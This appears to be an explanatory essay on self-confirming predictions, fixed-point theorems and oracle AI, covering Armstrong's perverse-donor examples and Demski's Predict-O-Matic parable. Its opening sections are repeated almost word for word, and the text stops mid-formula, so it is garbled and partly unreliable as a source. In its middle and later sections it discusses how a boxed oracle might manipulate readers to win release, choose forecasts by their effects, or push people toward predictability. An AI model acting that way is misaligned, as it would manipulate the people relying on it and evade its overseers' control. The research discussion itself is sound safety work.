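# Self-confirming predictions and fixed points in AI alignment, 2018–2019 and after

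## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast that people read can change the event it describes. A newspaper that reports trouble at a bank can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a traffic service that reports an empty road can draw enough drivers to fill it. Social scientists have argued about such forecasts since the 1920s. In 2018 and 2019 the subject came up again in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers asked what would happen if a very capable AI did nothing but predict, and people acted on its predictions. Some argued that such a system could settle on forecasts that make themselves true, and that requiring accuracy would not ensure that the resulting events were good.

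An AI that only answers questions or makes forecasts, and takes no other action, is usually called an oracle. The appeal was safety, since an AI that trades, sends messages or runs machinery can do harm at any step on the way to its goal, while an oracle leaves the acting to people, who are free to ignore its answer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an oracle could be safer and still useful for many purposes because it does not pursue goals on its own. In a stricter version, described in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), engineers also "box" the system so that it can affect the outside world only through a single channel for its answers. Both versions rely on a separation between giving an answer and acting on it. That separation is weak for forecasts of social events,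 because people routinely act on them and their actions often decide the event.

### The response function and its fixed points

Take a bank whose depositors read the newspaper. The paper publishes a probability p that the bank will suffer a run, and readers take the number into account when they decide whether to withdraw. Write f(p) for the probability of a run once the forecast p is in print. This rule f, which leads from a published forecast to the outcome that follows it, is the response function. Oesterheld and colleagues give it a formula for the sake of illustration:

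f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the paper prints 30%, the chance of a run becomes 24.6%, and if it prints 75%, the chance becomes about 77%, so both forecasts are wrong. But at 10%, 60% and 90%, the product in the formula is zero, so f(p) = p. These values are called fixed points of f. A forecast at a fixed point is a self-confirming prediction, for which the older name is a self-fulfilling prophecy. It is still accurate after everyone has read it and reacted.

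The baseline outcome is what would have happened if nobody had published a forecast, and the formula does not contain it. It is not f(0), because "no risk at all" is itself a forecast, and one that leads to an 8.1% chance of a run. Suppose that without a forecast, depositors would have run with probability 20%. There are still three forecasts that would be exactly right if published, but none of them is 20%.

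Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. If the profit without a forecast would be 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. A forecast p comes true if p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. So a person who asks for the accurate forecast of this company's profit needs to specify whether they mean 6, the profit without a forecast, or 10.5, the forecast that comes true.

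### When an accurate forecast exists

For a single probability, a fixed point must exist if the outcome f(p) varies continuously with the forecast p. This is not obvious, since people might always react so as to upset the forecast, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) show it with a drawing in *Performative Prediction*. The drawing is a square with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom, the outcome from 0 to 1 up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve of f crosses from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so it must touch the diagonal, and wherever it does, f(p) = p. In algebraic terms, f(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must be zero at some p from 0 to 1. For the bank, the difference is +0.081 at p = 0 and −0.054 at p = 1.

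Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result to forecasts made up of several numbers, such as a probability for each of ten candidates. It guarantees at least one fixed point when f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and when f maps a set of possible forecasts into itself. That set must be closed (it includes its own edges), bounded (it does not run off to infinity) and convex (the straight line between any two members stays inside). If the set is unbounded, there may be no fixed point. For example, if a price has no ceiling and always ends up one unit above the forecast, then f(p) = p + 1 and no forecast is ever right. The set of possible probability forecasts always meets all three conditions, so only continuity can be in doubt. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that the theorem yields existence "without uniqueness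 or stability".

Banach's theorem guarantees a single fixed point if f shrinks distances, meaning that there is a number L below 1 such that |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q| for any two forecasts p and q. Two different fixed points are then impossible, because f would leave the distance between them unchanged. The company's profit meets the condition with L = 0.6, so 10.5 is the only fixed point. The bank example does not meet it, because near 60%, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of a run by about 1.2 points, which allows three fixed points. Banach's condition is sufficient but not necessary. If higher forecasts always make the event less likely, as with traffic jams that drivers avoid once they hear of them, a continuous f falls while the diagonal rises, so the two cross exactly once, however steeply f falls.

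A fixed point may not exist if f can jump. Suppose the central bank steps in whenever the published forecast reaches 50%, that its help always prevents a run, and that without help a run is certain. Then f(p) is 1 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0 for every other, so no forecast equals the probability of a run that results from publishing it. Statisticians know this rule from an example by Oakes, which *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) restates. When outcomes follow the rule, no fixed forecasting procedure can be calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

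Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average with no continuity assumption on f. In the central bank example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%. A run then happens half the time, and the average forecast is 50%. But the forecasts are accurate only on average, since a run follows every forecast of 49.9% and no forecast of 50.1%. Perdomo's worked guarantees cover finite lists of checks that vary continuously with the forecast, so they don't cover a check that splits forecasts sharply at 50%.

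### The economists' version

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible using only economic theory and statistics. Any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the outcome it predicted. If the forecaster published a figure corrected for this reaction, people would react to the correction too, and so on without end. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used the example of a bank run to illustrate how a belief can make itself true.

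Two papers from 1954 answered the pessimists by using Brouwer's theorem to show that a public prediction can come true even though people react to it, provided the variables are bounded and the response is continuous. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices and distinguished public predictions from private ones, which have no effect because the public never hears them. Herbert Simon studied election polls, where voters may join the leading side or rally to the trailing one. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is private prediction, or working out what will happen if the prediction is not made public.

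Simon treats an electorate's response as continuous, although it must move in steps because votes come in whole numbers. I think this objection is minor.

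## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast that people read can change the event it describes. A newspaper report of trouble at a bank can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a traffic report of an empty road can draw enough drivers to fill it. Social scientists have argued about such forecasts since the 1920s. The subject came up again in 2018 and 2019 in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers asked what would happen if a very capable AI did nothing but predict, and people acted on its predictions. Some argued that such a system could settle on forecasts that make themselves true, and that requiring accuracy would not ensure that the resulting events were good.

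An AI that only answers questions or makes forecasts is usually called an oracle. Oracles appealed because they seemed safer than AIs that trade, send messages or run machinery, which can do harm at any step on the way to their goals. An oracle leaves the acting to people, who are free to ignore its answers. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) suggest that an oracle could be safer and still useful for many purposes because it does not pursue goals on its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe a stricter version in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, where engineers also "box" the system so that it can affect the outside world only through a single channel for its answers. Both versions depend on keeping answers separate from actions. That separation is weak for forecasts of social events, because people routinely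 act on them and those actions often decide the event.

### The response function and its fixed points

Take a bank whose depositors read the newspaper. The paper publishes a probability p that the bank will suffer a run, and readers take the number into account when they decide whether to withdraw. Write f(p) for the probability of a run once the forecast p is in print. This rule f, which leads from a published forecast to the outcome that follows it, is the response function. Oesterheld and colleagues give it a formula for the sake of illustration:

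f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the paper prints 30%, the chance of a run becomes 24.6%, and if it prints 75%, the chance becomes about 77%, so both forecasts are wrong. But at 10%, 60% and 90% the product in the formula is zero, and f(p) = p. Such a value is called a fixed point of f. A forecast at a fixed point is accurate after everyone has read it and reacted, and is called a self-confirming prediction or, in the older phrase, a self-fulfilling prophecy.

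The baseline outcome is what would have happened if nobody had published a forecast. The formula does not contain it. Even f(0) is not the baseline, since "no risk at all" is itself a forecast, and one that leads to an 8.1% chance of a run. Suppose that depositors would have run with probability 20% if no forecast had been published. The newspaper could then publish any of three forecasts that would prove exactly right, but none of them is 20%.

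In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit equals 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicts. If the baseline profit is 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. A forecast p comes true only if p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. Someone who asks for an accurate forecast of this company's profit could therefore mean either 6 or 10.5, and needs to specify which.

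### When an accurate forecast exists

People might always react in a way that upsets the forecast, so the existence of a fixed point needs an argument. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives one for a single probability, using a square with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the outcome from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal. If f is continuous, its curve runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, so it must touch the diagonal, and wherever it does, f(p) = p. In algebraic terms, f(p) − p is zero or more at p = 0 and zero or less at p = 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1. For the bank, the difference is +0.081 at p = 0 and −0.054 at p = 1.

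Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends the result to forecasts made up of several numbers, such as a probability for each of ten candidates. It guarantees at least one fixed point when f is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes gradually, and f maps a set of possible forecasts into itself. That set must be closed (it includes its own edges), bounded (it does not run off to infinity) and convex (the straight line between any two members stays inside). If a condition fails, there may be no fixed point. For example, if a price has no ceiling and always ends up one unit above the forecast, then f(p) = p + 1 and no forecast is ever right. Probabilities automatically satisfy the conditions on the set, so only continuity is in doubt for them. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that the theorem yields existence "without uniqueness or stability".

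Banach's theorem guarantees a single fixed point if f shrinks distances, meaning that for some number L below 1, |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q| for any two forecasts p and q. Two different fixed points are then impossible, because f would leave the distance between them unchanged. The company's profit meets this condition with L = 0.6, so 10.5 is the only fixed point. The bank does not meet it, because near 60%, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of a run by about 1.2 points. The theorem therefore does not rule out the bank's three fixed points. A fixed point can also be unique when Banach's condition fails. If higher forecasts always make the event less likely, as with traffic jams that drivers avoid once they hear of them, a continuous f falls while the diagonal rises, so the two cross exactly once, however steeply f falls.

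A fixed point may not exist if f jumps. Suppose the central bank steps in whenever the published forecast reaches 50%, that its help always prevents a run, and that without help a run is certain. Then f(p) is 1 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0 for every other forecast, so no forecast equals the probability that results from publishing it. Statisticians know this rule from an example by Oakes. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) restates the example, which shows that no deterministic forecasting algorithm can be calibrated against outcomes that follow the rule. An algorithm is calibrated if, for instance, events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

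A forecaster can do better by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average, without assuming that f is continuous. In the central bank example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%. A run then happens half the time, and the average forecast is 50%. This accuracy is limited, because a reader who separates the two forecasts will find that a run followed every forecast of 49.9% and none of 50.1%.

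### The economists' version

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible using only economic theory and statistics. People would act on any forecast with enough authority, and their actions would change the outcome it predicted. If the forecaster published a figure corrected for this reaction, people would react to the correction too, and so on without end. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton used the example of a bank run to illustrate how expecting something can make it happen.

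Two papers from 1954 replied to the pessimists by using Brouwer's theorem to show that a public prediction can come true even though people react to it, so long as the variables are bounded and the response is continuous. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices and distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may join the side that is ahead or rally to the side that is behind. Votes come in whole numbers, so an electorate responds in steps rather than continuously, but if voters switch one at a time as the forecast rises, some forecast is right to within a vote. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting lies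 with private prediction, which means working out what will happen if the forecast is not made public.

Grunberg and Modigliani had proved only that a correct public forecast exists, but readers soon took the theorem to show more. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they corrected Roger Buck, who had thought the theorem depended on a chain of corrected forecasts that converges on the right one. The bank example illustrates the difference between existence and convergence. A newspaper that starts at 50%, and each time prints the probability that its last forecast produced, will publish 47.6%, then 44.6%, and move towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, its forecasts climb towards 90%. There is also a fixed point at 60%, but the forecasts reach it only if they start there.

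The existence of a self-confirming forecast does not mean that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief gives a different fixed point. Perdomo observes that the 1954 papers left open how to find such forecasts efficiently. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

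The 1954 theorem also doesn't address whether the outcome is good. A 10% chance of a bank run and a 90% chance satisfy it equally well, though the difference would matter a great deal to depositors. The papers were meant only to show that social scientists could make correct predictions in public, so this omission was not a fault. It becomes a serious gap if the forecaster is a powerful machine and its builders have asked only for accuracy.

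### The same worry about oracles

In a 2012 online debate about oracle AI, one commenter described the problem in close to its later form. An oracle is designed to issue the predictions that its model rates most likely to be correct. A powerful enough oracle can also model the effects of giving people each possible prediction. It would therefore issue self-fulfilling prophecies without regard for human values.

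Others thought this depended on how engineers built the system. To exploit its own influence, a system would have to work out how accurate each candidate prediction would be if issued, then pick the best. They argued that a plain predictor has no such step, and that somebody would more or less have to add it deliberately. Others replied that a general predictor might come to treat its own behaviour as one more fact about the world, one on which it had plenty of data. There was some agreement that a prediction consisting of a single number could hardly do much harm, but less agreement about predictions containing a great many numbers. Nobody had proposed a specific algorithm, so the exchange could not settle much, but the central question was already whether a system trained or built to be accurate will *choose* among forecasts by their effects.

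In a 2017 paper, revised in 2018, Armstrong and O'Rourke formalised the broader danger and helped make manipulation through answers a research topic. They wrote that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through what it tells people. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and release brings it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will therefore give such an answer. They conceded that nobody knows how easily an AI could manipulate people in this way, but argued that a design that is safe in the hardest case should be safe in easier ones. One of the two designs they proposed rewards the oracle only when nobody gets to read its answer.

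The assumption that an oracle schemes for its release is much stronger than the one the commenter made in 2012. An oracle can make a self-confirming forecast even if its only goal is to score well on the question it was asked. Armstrong and O'Rourke cover this case too, with the example of a prediction that a stock will rise, which may prompt investors to bid it up. They say the worst questions to ask an oracle whose answers people read are those where it can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it.

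### How to mark a forecaster

The standard way to score probability forecasts is with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule computes a score from the reported probability and the actual outcome, and no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting p when the event has probability q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q. One strictly proper rule is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, the negative of this score is the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models.

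The quadratic rule shows most plainly how the thing works. The forecaster pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. When the event has probability q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and this rearranges to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The squared error (p − q)² vanishes when the report is honest. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event itself is, and the forecaster can do nothing about it. That last clause hides an assumption, which is that q stays where it is while the forecaster considers different values of p. It is harmless for a forecast of an eclipse. For the bank, q is f(p), and the penalty becomes

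(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The report now affects both the error and the uncertainty, so a forecaster can lower the penalty by making the outcome more certain as well as by describing it correctly. The best-scoring report need not be a fixed point. At the bank's three fixed points, the error is zero and the penalty is just the uncertainty, which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. The quadratic score therefore treats the 10% and 90% fixed points equally, although the bank will probably survive at one and probably fail at the other.

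## The argument that accurate forecasts can be arbitrarily bad

A shaky bank might have reached the fixed point at 10% or the one at 90% without a newspaper's influence. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the 2017 paper on oracles, argued that accuracy doesn't guarantee this. He described situations in which the only accurate forecast has no connection with what would have happened without a forecast.

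### The perverse donor

A rich donor is willing to give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the size of the gift, then changes the cheque to £1 less than the prediction. If the charity predicts £1,000,000, it gets £999,999. The only accurate forecast is £0, because the donor can't give less than nothing, and a charity that makes this forecast gets nothing.

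A second donor starts with the same cheque but adds £1 to whatever the charity predicts, up to the £2,000,000 limit, so every prediction is too low except £2,000,000. For almost any prediction the two donors' gifts would differ by only £2, yet their accurate forecasts are £2,000,000 apart. The size of the adjustment makes no difference, so the accurate forecast is also £0 for a donor who takes off a penny. If the first donor could fine the charity, the accurate forecast would be the largest possible fine.

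One commenter asked why the charity's number was a prediction, since the sensible choice is to name the highest figure. A charity that told the perverse donor £2,000,000 would receive £1,999,999, an excellent result even though the forecast was wrong. Armstrong replied that the choice is obvious for anyone who wants income, but his example concerned a forecaster whose only goal is accuracy.

The size of the original cheque doesn't affect the result because neither donor's response depends on it. For a prediction P, the first donor gives P − 1, or nothing if P is below 1. The second gives P + 1, or £2,000,000 if that is less. The original cheque could have been for £5 instead of £1,000,000 with the same result. The baseline did matter for the companies that Armstrong and O'Rourke invented for an experiment in 2017. Their profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25, and 70% of that figure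 carried over whatever the oracle predicted. Each company's fixed point was 1.75 times its baseline, so a company that would have done well without a forecast also did well with one.

Armstrong used Greek myth, where many prophecies come true only because people try to avoid them, to distinguish a prediction that is true from one that is true even when everybody knows it. In a companion piece, *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), he wrote that we have no idea where a self-confirming forecast might lie unless we understand the structure of the world very well. He found the baseline much easier to interpret because its definition doesn't depend on the forecast.

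Asking for less precision does not make the amount on the cheque relevant again. If a prediction need only be within £1 of the gift, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 passes, and the average of these is £1,000,000, the amount on the cheque. Armstrong pointed out that this is a coincidence, because the average would be the same if the cheque had been for some other sum. Another perverse donor could miss by £1 for predictions between £50,000 and £60,000, for example, and by £2 for all others. Only predictions in that range would then pass, and the range has nothing to do with the cheque either. The looser standard accepts more forecasts, but it still compares each of them with the gift that follows it.

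With some donors, no forecast the charity makes can be accurate. Suppose the generous donor dislikes greed and gives nothing if the charity predicts more than £1,999,999. A prediction of £2,000,000 then brings nothing, and every lower prediction is £1 too low. This sudden drop to zero breaks the continuity that the existence theorems require. A commenter pointed out that some forecasts would still be closer than others, and suggested a donor who makes them all equally wrong by giving £1 more than any prediction below £1,000,000 and £1 less than any other. Armstrong didn't think the lack of an accurate forecast was the main problem. He worried more about a forecaster that meets such donors regularly and keeps refining its predictions, because the feedback alone determines where it ends up, regardless of how generous the donors originally were.

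Few people will meet a donor like this, but two people who simply want money can create the same rule between them. *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches* describes a game in which two players each name a sum from £0 to £1,000,000, to the penny. Both receive the lower sum, and whoever named the higher one pays the other £0.02. A player who expects the other to name £1,000,000 does best by naming £999,999.99, which brings in £1,000,000.01 after the payment. But the other player can anticipate this and go a penny lower, because the best reply to any sum above zero is a penny less. This is the perverse donor's rule with a penny in place of a pound. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone, is for both to name £0. The post's author would ignore the equilibrium and name £1,000,000 or a penny less. Most people would probably do something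 similar, and if they did, their response to a forecast of the other player's choice would be much less extreme than the theory implies.

### Forecasts that suggest a new plan

Armstrong accepted that the donor was far-fetched. Several people usually deliberate over a real donation, and no donor can give more money than they have. Self-fulfilling predictions do occur, notably in politics, but he thought they mostly occur where events could already have gone either way. So he conceded that in practice an accurate forecast and the baseline are usually not too far apart. He made an exception for questions like which stock on an exchange is the most undervalued, where the answer amounts to advice on what to buy.

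The concession assumes that a forecast doesn't change people's behaviour much, but in Armstrong's other examples it does. The owner of a company worth a million dollars, with a yearly profit of $100,000, asks an AI to predict next year's expected profit. The AI answers zero. The owner concludes that it has foreseen some serious problem and gives up, so the company folds and the forecast comes true. The owner's reaction would be reasonable if the AI reported the baseline, but if it reports fixed points, the company may have had no problem apart from the forecast.

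Suppose instead that the AI answers ten million dollars, ten times what the whole company is worth. The owner looks through the company's projects to see how this could happen. Most are solid and dull, but one is a gamble with a huge payoff. Since nothing else could produce such a profit, the owner cancels the rest and puts all the money into the gamble, which succeeds with the unexpected funding. The owner asked for an *expected* profit, so the forecast would also be exactly right if the gamble had a one-in-ten chance of making $100 million and otherwise made nothing.

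In the most exotic case, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which spell SUPERINT if A is 1, B is 2 and so on. The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then earns exactly the profit needed to make the forecast true in expectation. Armstrong stressed that the AI need not be malicious or want a superintelligence built. It might only have found that this number would be correct once announced.

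The company cases support a weaker conclusion than the donor case, where the only accurate forecast is an extreme one. If the AI had predicted $100,000, the owner would presumably have carried on as before and made about $100,000, so the ordinary forecast is accurate too, but it isn't the only one. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives a more everyday version, in which a founder asks for the probability that her start-up will succeed and her investors also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would each be accurate, and so would 0.8, though only precariously. The founder's question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among these numbers, so whichever it picks, it decides something about her future on other grounds.

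People disagree about whether distance from the baseline is a fault. One commenter on Armstrong's examples thought that the baseline is usually what we want to know, but that it is philosophically trickier to ask for and only informative if people wouldn't behave strangely if they found themselves without a forecast. Heitzig argues that once the founder has read the answer, any forecast that assumes she hasn't describes the wrong world. In his view, people consult an oracle to be influenced by it, and the danger is letting the system choose among several answers that would all come true. I think the founder could use both numbers. When deciding whether to close the business, she needs to know how it would do without the forecast, but next year's budget depends on what will happen now that the forecast is out. Armstrong suggested comparing the two, because a large gap is a sign that the forecast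 could be manipulative.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Armstrong's examples support two separate claims. The first is that an accurate forecast can be far from the baseline. It concerns how people respond to forecasts, and would hold even if nobody ever built an AI. The second is that a capable predictor would find these distant forecasts and announce them.

A simple calculation, which isn't Armstrong's, shows what the claim about distance requires. Suppose that the outcome follows a straight line:

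outcome = c + s × forecast

Here c is the outcome after a forecast of zero, and s is how much the outcome rises when the forecast rises by one. An accurate forecast p satisfies p = c + sp, so p = c/(1 − s). With c = 10, the accurate forecast depends on s as follows.

| Strength of feedback (s) | Accurate forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |

When half of any change in the forecast passes through to the outcome, the accurate forecast is only twice c. It becomes very large only as s approaches 1. At s = 1 the outcome is always 10 more than the forecast, so the only accurate forecast is at the ceiling, if there is one. Both donors have s = 1, with c = −1 for the perverse one and c = 1 for the generous one, so a difference of a pound, or even a penny, is enough to move the accurate forecast to the end of the range. If s = 1 and c = 0, the donor pays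 whatever the charity predicts, so every forecast is accurate.

When s is above 1, repeated corrections can move forecasts towards the ends of the range even though an accurate forecast exists between them. If c = −10, s = 1.1 and outcomes are confined to the range from 0 to 1,000, forecasts of 0, 100 and 1,000 are all accurate. A forecast of 110 leads to an outcome of 111, and if the forecaster raises the forecast to 111, the outcome will again be higher than the forecast.

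The table doesn't yet give the distance from the baseline, because c isn't the baseline. If b is the baseline, then

accurate forecast − b = (f(b) − b)/(1 − s)

The numerator is how far the outcome moves from b when the forecaster announces b. For the 2017 company, with a baseline of 6, the outcome moves by 1.8. Dividing by 0.4 gives 4.5, the distance from the baseline to the fixed point at 10.5. If a forecast that matches what people already expected doesn't change their behavior, the numerator is zero and the baseline is itself an accurate forecast.

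Armstrong wrote that an arbitrarily tiny mismatch at ordinary outcomes can push the self-confirming outcome arbitrarily far away. By the formula, this is true only when s is close to 1. A mismatch of 1 moves the accurate forecast by 2 if s is 0.5, and by 100 if s is 0.99. A similar bound holds when the response isn't a straight line. If f meets Banach's condition for some L below 1, the fixed point is at most |f(b) − b|/(1 − L) from the baseline. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a world with L below 1 "dampens" the influence of a prediction. They prove a bound with the same factor 1/(1 − L), but on the distance from the best-scoring forecast to the fixed point.

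The company cases show how feedback can reach this strength without anyone being perverse. Forecasts close to $100,000 would hardly affect the owner's plans, so the slope there is near zero. But a forecast of $10 million leads to a profit of $10 million, so between the two, forecast and profit both rise by $9.9 million. Feedback must average one-for-one between any two accurate forecasts, however weak it is near either of them. In the company's case, all of the feedback comes from the owner doing something new. Someone testing whether a forecaster is safe could make small changes to the usual forecast, see almost no effect on profits, and easily conclude that the distant fixed points didn't exist.

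An accurate forecast can therefore be arbitrarily bad only if feedback is near or above one-for-one, or if people respond to a surprising forecast by doing something they would not otherwise have done. The outcome must also be bad, and distance from the baseline doesn't determine that. The generous donor's accurate forecast is as far from the cheque as the perverse donor's, but the charity would welcome it. A probability can never be more than 1 away from its baseline, but a move from 10% to 90% is terrible if the event is a war.

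### Whether a predictor would find the distant forecasts

The commenter who had asked why the charity's number was a prediction also complained that *any* arbitrary scenario can be arbitrarily bad, and asked what made these topics special. The complaint is fair for the donor example, since whoever invents the response function can put the fixed point anywhere. But requiring accuracy was supposed to limit the harm an oracle could do, and the example shows that accuracy alone doesn't limit it. How much this matters in practice depends on which responses are common and what a predictor can discover.

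Armstrong named two things that would decide whether a purely predictive AI led people into what he called exotic corners. The first was how self-confirming the exotic forecasts are compared with the mundane ones, which he found very hard to judge and was nervous about trusting to intuition. The second was whether the AI could explore well enough to find such forecasts, and he granted that many designs face a practical barrier here. A simple sequence predictor, which guesses the next item in a series from the earlier ones, may not have a good enough model of the world to reveal that exotic forecasts exist. A system that has only ever given standard stock market forecasts is unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one.

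The same commenter thought this barrier was decisive. Perverse behaviour will of course defeat a naive predictor that doesn't model it, the commenter argued, but such a predictor also can't open up new strategies, because the past data it learned from doesn't contain them. Armstrong replied that the predictor might learn gradually. People change their behaviour a little even in response to standard forecasts, so the AI would learn to give whichever of these best confirm themselves, and would gain experience of manipulating people as it did so. He expected forecasts of zero profit, followed by stockholders closing the company, to become quite standard. The exotic manipulations would then be a continuation of what the AI was already doing.

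This reply works only if the AI keeps learning from what happens after people read its forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an oracle trained on historical data, which contain no case in which the oracle's own forecast affected the outcome. It is therefore unclear whether the oracle will predict the world as its forecast will change it, or as it would have been without the forecast. An oracle that did take its influence into account would have a reason to consider unusual forecasts that make the world easier to predict. Because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everybody is dead.

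Gradual learning also explains some of Armstrong's cases better than others. The gloomier a profit forecast, the more it might discourage an owner, so an AI could work its way down to zero in small steps. It couldn't reach SUPERINT this way, because a forecast one penny lower spells SUPERINS, and the AI gets no credit for coming close. It would have to work out the whole plan in advance from a detailed model of its reader, including how the reader would split the digits into letters, since the same string can also spell SBAPERINT.

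## The Predict-O-Matic parable and the dispute over ordinary training

Armstrong's gradual learner needs a training process that responds to the effects of the learner's forecasts. In October 2019 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, that started an argument about whether ordinary machine learning works like that. The story is part of his series *Partial Agency* (2019). According to the summary in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, it is about a forecasting machine that is ostensibly built for accuracy and ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, they rise, and many people vote based on its predictions. The story also raises the worry that the machine will nudge people into becoming easier to predict.

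Demski wrote afterwards that he mainly wanted to understand how such a system would behave. He didn't endorse any of the characters' views, and he meant the ending partly to indicate that none of them had got it right. The debate that followed still took its framing from their remarks.

In the first conversation, an intern argues that a question can have several self-confirming answers, so the machine will have to choose among them somehow. An engineer isn't sure whether the machine accounts for how a prediction changes the probability of the event, because the machine's answer "isn't really separate from the expected observation". If the answer and the expectation are the same entry in the machine's model, the probability of the event given the prediction is the probability of an event given itself, which is always one. Every forecast would pass a test based on that probability, so the test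 wouldn't help a newspaper decide what to print about the bank.

One reader took the engineer to mean that the machine should check whether each prediction would still be accurate once announced, adjust it if not, and repeat until small corrections brought it to a fixed point. But the story's mathematician explains why a learning algorithm might never settle, and could instead cycle or wander indefinitely. Take the central bank that steps in whenever the published forecast reaches 50%. A learner that publishes the last outcome as its next forecast will announce 0% and see a run, then announce 100% and see none, then announce 0% again. Demski used fashions to illustrate both kinds of response. Neckties lasted in business because everyone knew that everyone wore them, while other trends lose their effect once too many people follow them.

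He knew of one algorithm that does what the intern describes. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, searches exhaustively for fixed points and can select among them by some criterion. The search takes an extreme amount of computation, and ordinary learning algorithms do nothing like it. They make the machine's next answer more like what it has just observed. The mathematician contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions and so encourages it to choose outputs strategically.

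### Rewards for improving on other forecasts

An economist in the story compares the learning algorithm to a prediction market, where traders profit by correcting the price. Demski noticed that paying people to reduce a market's error looks exactly like paying them to create information, which they can do by making the world more chaotic.

The following calculation, which isn't Demski's, uses the logarithmic score to show the effect. Suppose the market price implies a 10% chance that the bank will fail. A trader who moves the price earns the logarithm of the new probability of whatever happens, minus the logarithm of the old one. Someone who secretly makes sure that the bank survives, and moves the price to 0%, earns ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. Someone who brings the bank down, and moves the price to 100%, earns ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, which is about 22 times as much. Survival earns less because the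 price already made it 90% likely, which left little error to correct. If other traders catch on and the price rises to 90%, rescuing the bank earns more than sabotaging it. The two earn the same only at 50%, which fits Demski's guess that repetition would push events towards the greatest possible uncertainty.

A forecaster scored only on accuracy has the opposite incentive, because it scores best when outcomes are easy to predict. So the fear that people will become too predictable and the fear that the world will become too surprising come from different ways of scoring forecasts.

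The market argument applies to a single machine only if something like a market operates inside it, with parts of the system gaining influence whenever they correct the rest. A reader of the story made up a numerical case. The system's performance is

performance = 1 − 2^(−xy)

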